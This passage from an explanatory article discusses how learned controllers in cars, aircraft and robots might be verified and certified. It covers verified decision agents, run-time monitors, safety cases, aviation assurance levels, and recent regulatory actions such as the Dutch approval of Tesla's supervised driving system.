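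A nuclear inspector might instead ask, "why can't you go to waypoint X?" The agent then evaluates the instruction without moving the rover, finds the condition that fails and passes it to the explainer. The answer might be that X is closer to a drum than the rules allow. If no condition fails, the inspector has found a missing rule before anyone is in danger. Inspectors could do these dry runs before engineers install the agent in a robot.

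A dry run answers only the question someone asks, using the beliefs the agent has at that moment. AJPF can check every combination of beliefs, but the user has to write the property to be checked in logic. The two methods would work well together, but the design remains untested. Luckcuck and colleagues had not built it, and current agents would need a modified reasoning cycle to do a dry run.

### When a network also makes the decisions

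Moving the important decisions into a readable program requires a point where perception ends and decision begins. A network trained end to end, as Tesla describes its recent driving software, may not have such a point, so it may never produce a belief such as "the light is red" for an agent to act on. A probe might extract that belief from the network, but the network may not use it when driving. An agent that received the probe's output could still veto the network's commands, as a monitor does, but it could not explain why the network chose them, because the agent did not make the choice.

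A language model that plans in words fits the layered design more easily. Fisher told Muehlhauser that his team keeps planners in separate, lower modules, and that the agent chooses among their plans. A language model could be one of those planners. AJPF could then treat its proposals as another kind of unpredictable input and check how the agent responds to each.

What verification can prove depends on what the agent examines. The satellite agent requested a route from another component and passed it on without examining it, so Dennis and colleagues could replace every route with the placeholder name "plan". Their proofs hold for any route, but only because they assume that following it leads to the right place. If a language model proposes "overtake the lorry, then take the next exit" and the agent accepts without checking, the important decision is back in the opaque layer, even though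 the agent at the top is verified. The agent has to check each step against its beliefs, for example that the right-hand lane is clear, and reject any step that fails.

Engineers can also have the language model write the agent's plans before the machine goes into service. Reviewers and a model checker can then examine the finished plans, much as a reviewer can read the evolved program that lands a simulated spacecraft, and the language model never runs in the vehicle. This makes the agent less flexible, because it will have no plan for a situation that nobody anticipated. A car with such an agent might still wait at a junction for a minute, but engineers could see from its log which conditions had failed.

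## Making the safety case to a certifying authority

The maker of a learned controller may have proofs, test results, a monitor and some explanations, but has to persuade an authority that together they are enough before the machine can go into service. A safety case is a document that sets out a claim, the evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The claim might be "this car is acceptably safe on dry roads by day". British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

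### A case for the braking car

Suppose a camera network estimates the distance d, the small braking network sets the brakes, and a monitor with its own radar can apply the brakes fully. The maker claims that on dry roads in daytime, the car will hit a stationary obstacle on at most one approach in 10 million.

| Step in the argument | Evidence that can carry it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping before obstacles is the right requirement | Expert review, traffic simulation | The list of dangers may be incomplete, for example if hard braking causes a rear-end crash |
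| The distance estimate is within 2 m of the truth | Tests on recorded images, with explanations to suggest which conditions to test | Rare sights missing from the tests |
| Given such an estimate, the network brakes hard enough | Proof | The proof assumes that the brakes deliver what the network commands |
| If the estimate is wrong, the monitor stops the car | Proof of the switching rule, tests of radar and brakes | Obstacles that mislead camera and radar together |
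| The car drives only on dry roads by day | Tests of the sensors for rain and darkness | A wet patch that the sensors miss |
| The maker finds and corrects faults after release | Logs and incident reports | Retraining invalidates the proof and weakens the old tests |

The verifier has to prove what the barrier proof assumes, which is braking of more than 6 m/s² when the true distance is v²/12, or 33.3 m at 20 m/s. Because the distance estimate may be off by 2 m, the verifier has to prove this for every estimate from 31.3 to 35.3 m at that speed.

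A good argument can also greatly reduce the testing needed. By the rule of three, testing the whole claim directly takes 30 million approaches without a collision. The maker can instead show that the distance estimate is wrong on at most one approach in 10,000 and that the monitor misses at most one in 1,000 of those errors. This takes 30,000 approaches and 3,000 staged errors, all without a failure. The two rates multiply to one in 10 million only if camera and radar fail independently. An examiner should question that assumption hardest, because it replaces almost 30 million test approaches.

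### What aviation authorities accept

US and European authorities accept DO-178C, published in 2011, as the standard for airborne software. It gives software a level that depends on the worst effect a failure could have. Developers write requirements, trace them to code and tests, and at the higher levels measure how much of the code the tests run. The limits below are the usual guidelines for large airliners, and the last column applies the rule of three.

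| Level | Worst effect | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| E | None | No limit | None |

Developers cannot trace requirements through to code in a trained network. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledges this problem in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, because conventional assurance techniques assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. The FAA still expects its existing regulations to be adequate for trained networks. They require only that equipment performs its intended function and that the maker reduces the risk from failures to an acceptable level. The industry lacks an accepted way to show that a network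 meets these requirements.

In early December 2026, no aviation standard written specifically for learned software is in force:

| Document | Status | Learned software covered |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 as a plan, not a rule | Fixed networks, starting with low-risk uses |
| European concept paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 as guidance | Systems that assist people or act under their oversight |
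| European concept paper, Issue 3 | Draft from June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and operation with no person present |
| European detailed specifications (NPA 2025-07) | Proposed in November 2025 | AI in the aviation domains that the EU's AI Act names |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Fixed networks trained on examples with known answers, up to level C |

The European dates come from EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, which says it took comments on Issue 3 until 12 August. The last document is a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE. According to their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and still planned to publish the standard in June 2026. The December date comes from *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group's page.

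Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline on examples with known answers, and none at level A or B. EASA also will not lower a network's level merely because it is one part of a larger system. The joint standard has the same limits on training and level, which rules out learning in service. The FAA regards software that keeps learning in flight as a research topic that may need new regulations, and it requires each new version of a fixed network to be assured again.

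The joint standard's first issue does not cover controllers trained by reinforcement learning, like the one that pointed the InnoCube satellite. It would also exclude a network that flies an airliner, however it was trained, because of its assurance level. EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants technical explanations for developers and certifiers, and usable ones for pilots and other operators. Where full insight into a network is impossible, EASA expects extra safety measures. Its guidance suggests heat maps, among other techniques, although some kinds don't reflect what a network has learned. EASA now words the requirement more flexibly, saying that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context.

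The FAA has described six characteristics that an applicant should turn into requirements: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data. None of them requires the applicant to explain why the network produced a particular output. A verification tool can help check sensitivity, at least for a small network.

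The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify one network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results. The FAA then approved a document setting out how such evidence could satisfy its regulations. This is a useful precedent, but the network is at level D and only gives advice. This account of the agreement also comes partly from Collins, where Cofer works.

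### Must a carmaker show how the system decides?

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It requires the maker to write a safety case and have an independent assessor examine it, but sets no failure rate or driving test. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification for AI in road vehicles. It covers the development of a learned component in more detail than UL 4600, including requirements, data, training and testing, as well as monitoring after release. Explainability is one property that can support the maker's safety argument.

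A UN forum adopted global rules on fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules will have legal force in countries that apply them, and UN News (2026) expected them to take effect about a month after adoption. An automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer must support this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data.

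According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the draft relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. A manufacturer therefore needs more than good performance figures, but the additional evidence mainly concerns its own organisation and methods.

None of the three documents requires a carmaker to explain how a network's weights lead to its decisions, so an end-to-end network could in principle satisfy all three. The recorder would help an investigator establish what happened in a crash, though perhaps in less detail than Uber's log did after the Tempe crash.

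### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it properly. The systems must keep logs, and the people who oversee them must be able to understand their limits, override them and stop them. These requirements were due to start in 2026 and 2027, but the EU has postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

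Neither date applies directly to aircraft or cars. The Act leaves them to their own safety laws but requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 108 sets this requirement for aviation, and similar articles cover road vehicles. EASA drew up its proposed specifications in response to Article 108. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

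The oversight duty will need adapting for fast controllers. Nobody can interpret a braking command before it takes effect, so useful oversight of a braking network has to consist mostly of setting limits in advance and examining records afterwards.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). If the approved version is trained end to end, as Tesla describes its recent software, the approval is a rare case of an authority accepting a largely opaque controller for public roads. RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* contrasts the European system, where an authority approves a vehicle in advance, with the US system, where makers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them later. RDW also warns that the European and American versions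 of the software are not directly comparable.

Tesla needed an exemption because existing EU rules did not allow its system on city streets. According to the Finnish authority Traficom, an applicant must show at least as much safety as current requirements provide. The legal test therefore concerns the level of safety and does not require a readable design.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists the main evidence:

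- RDW made more than 1,000 test runs of its own, on tracks and public roads.
- Testing took over 3,000 hours and covered busy city traffic and extreme weather.
- Tesla supplied data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe with the system on.
- Analysts compared these data with data from recent Teslas without the system.
- RDW checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own experts reviewed the statistics.

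RDW also required monthly reports instead of the usual annual ones. The whole file may contain more detail about the design, but RDW does not publish it in full because makers submit commercially sensitive information.

A distance of 1.8 million km is too short to show much about injuries. Even if none occurred, the true rate could still be one every 600,000 km. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, it takes about 6.3 million km to show that a reported-injury rate is no worse than American drivers'. After the approval, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas drove about 24 million km with what RDW calls no relevant incidents. That distance is long enough to be informative about injuries, if "relevant" includes them all, but the record covers the system and an attentive driver together, so it can't show how often the network would have crashed alone. RDW's case therefore depends a good deal on the cameras that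 check whether the driver is watching the road.

Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla gave Dutch and Swedish regulators its own published safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading marketing. The Dutch regulator, RDW, says it did not rely on Tesla's information alone, but the data behind its decision remain confidential. Reuters also quotes Norway's agency as telling drivers that Tesla claims more safety in its public statistics than the data under review show.

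France's transport minister said the country would not approve Tesla's driver-assist system in its current form, partly because of speeding. Cook reports in *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote* that Tesla has since cut the permitted margin above the speed limit from 50% to 10%. In a 30 km/h zone, this lowers the top speed from 45 to 33 km/h and, with braking of 8 m/s², shortens the braking distance from 9.8 m to 5.3 m. Regulators could dispute that margin without interpreting the network's weights.

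Italy has become the 12th European country to allow the system. An EU-wide vote may take place on 15 December, according to *Q&A* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group. In an earlier letter, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC objected that a yes vote would oblige the Commission to propose changes to the UN rules for all assisted driving, even though the committee votes behind closed doors.

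### Rules on results or rules on construction

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is unhappy with the draft joint standard because it focuses more on how developers build a network than on evaluating the network that goes into the aircraft. The committee calls its draft performance-based, but most of its work concerns requirements, data management, training and verification. AIA, the US aerospace industry association, wants new rules only where regulators find real gaps.

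The case for rules on results is that a carefully built network can still be bad, because good training data do not guarantee that it learned the right thing. Rules on construction can also exclude a good controller because of the method that produced it. For example, the first issue of the joint standard excludes reinforcement learning.

Those who want rules on how systems are built can reply that test results mean little without records of how developers obtained them. A detector that finds 99.9% of pedestrians in 10,000 test images may be excellent, or its developers may have trained it on the same images, and a certifying authority can tell which only from the development records. RDW was judging results, but it still had to examine how Tesla gathered its data.

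How much this disagreement matters depends on the level. A maker can show the level D limit in 3,000 hours. For level C, 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could collect the 300,000 hours in one year, with the network running but not in control. A rule on results is workable there if someone checks the records. At level A nobody can measure the result, so for ordinary software the authorities rely on evidence about construction, such as requirements, code review and coverage. Even this evidence does not demonstrate that the software meets the billion-hour target.

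An opaque network also lacks much of that evidence, so opacity does the most harm at the levels where testing can help least. A proof about the finished network could satisfy both camps, since it evaluates what goes into the aircraft and covers cases that testing could not reach. EASA is considering such proofs, along with run-time monitors, as ways to comply. The proofs are realistic for a small network that works from measured speeds and distances. Neither kind of rule yet offers a route to level A for a network that must recognise a runway or a pedestrian in a camera image.
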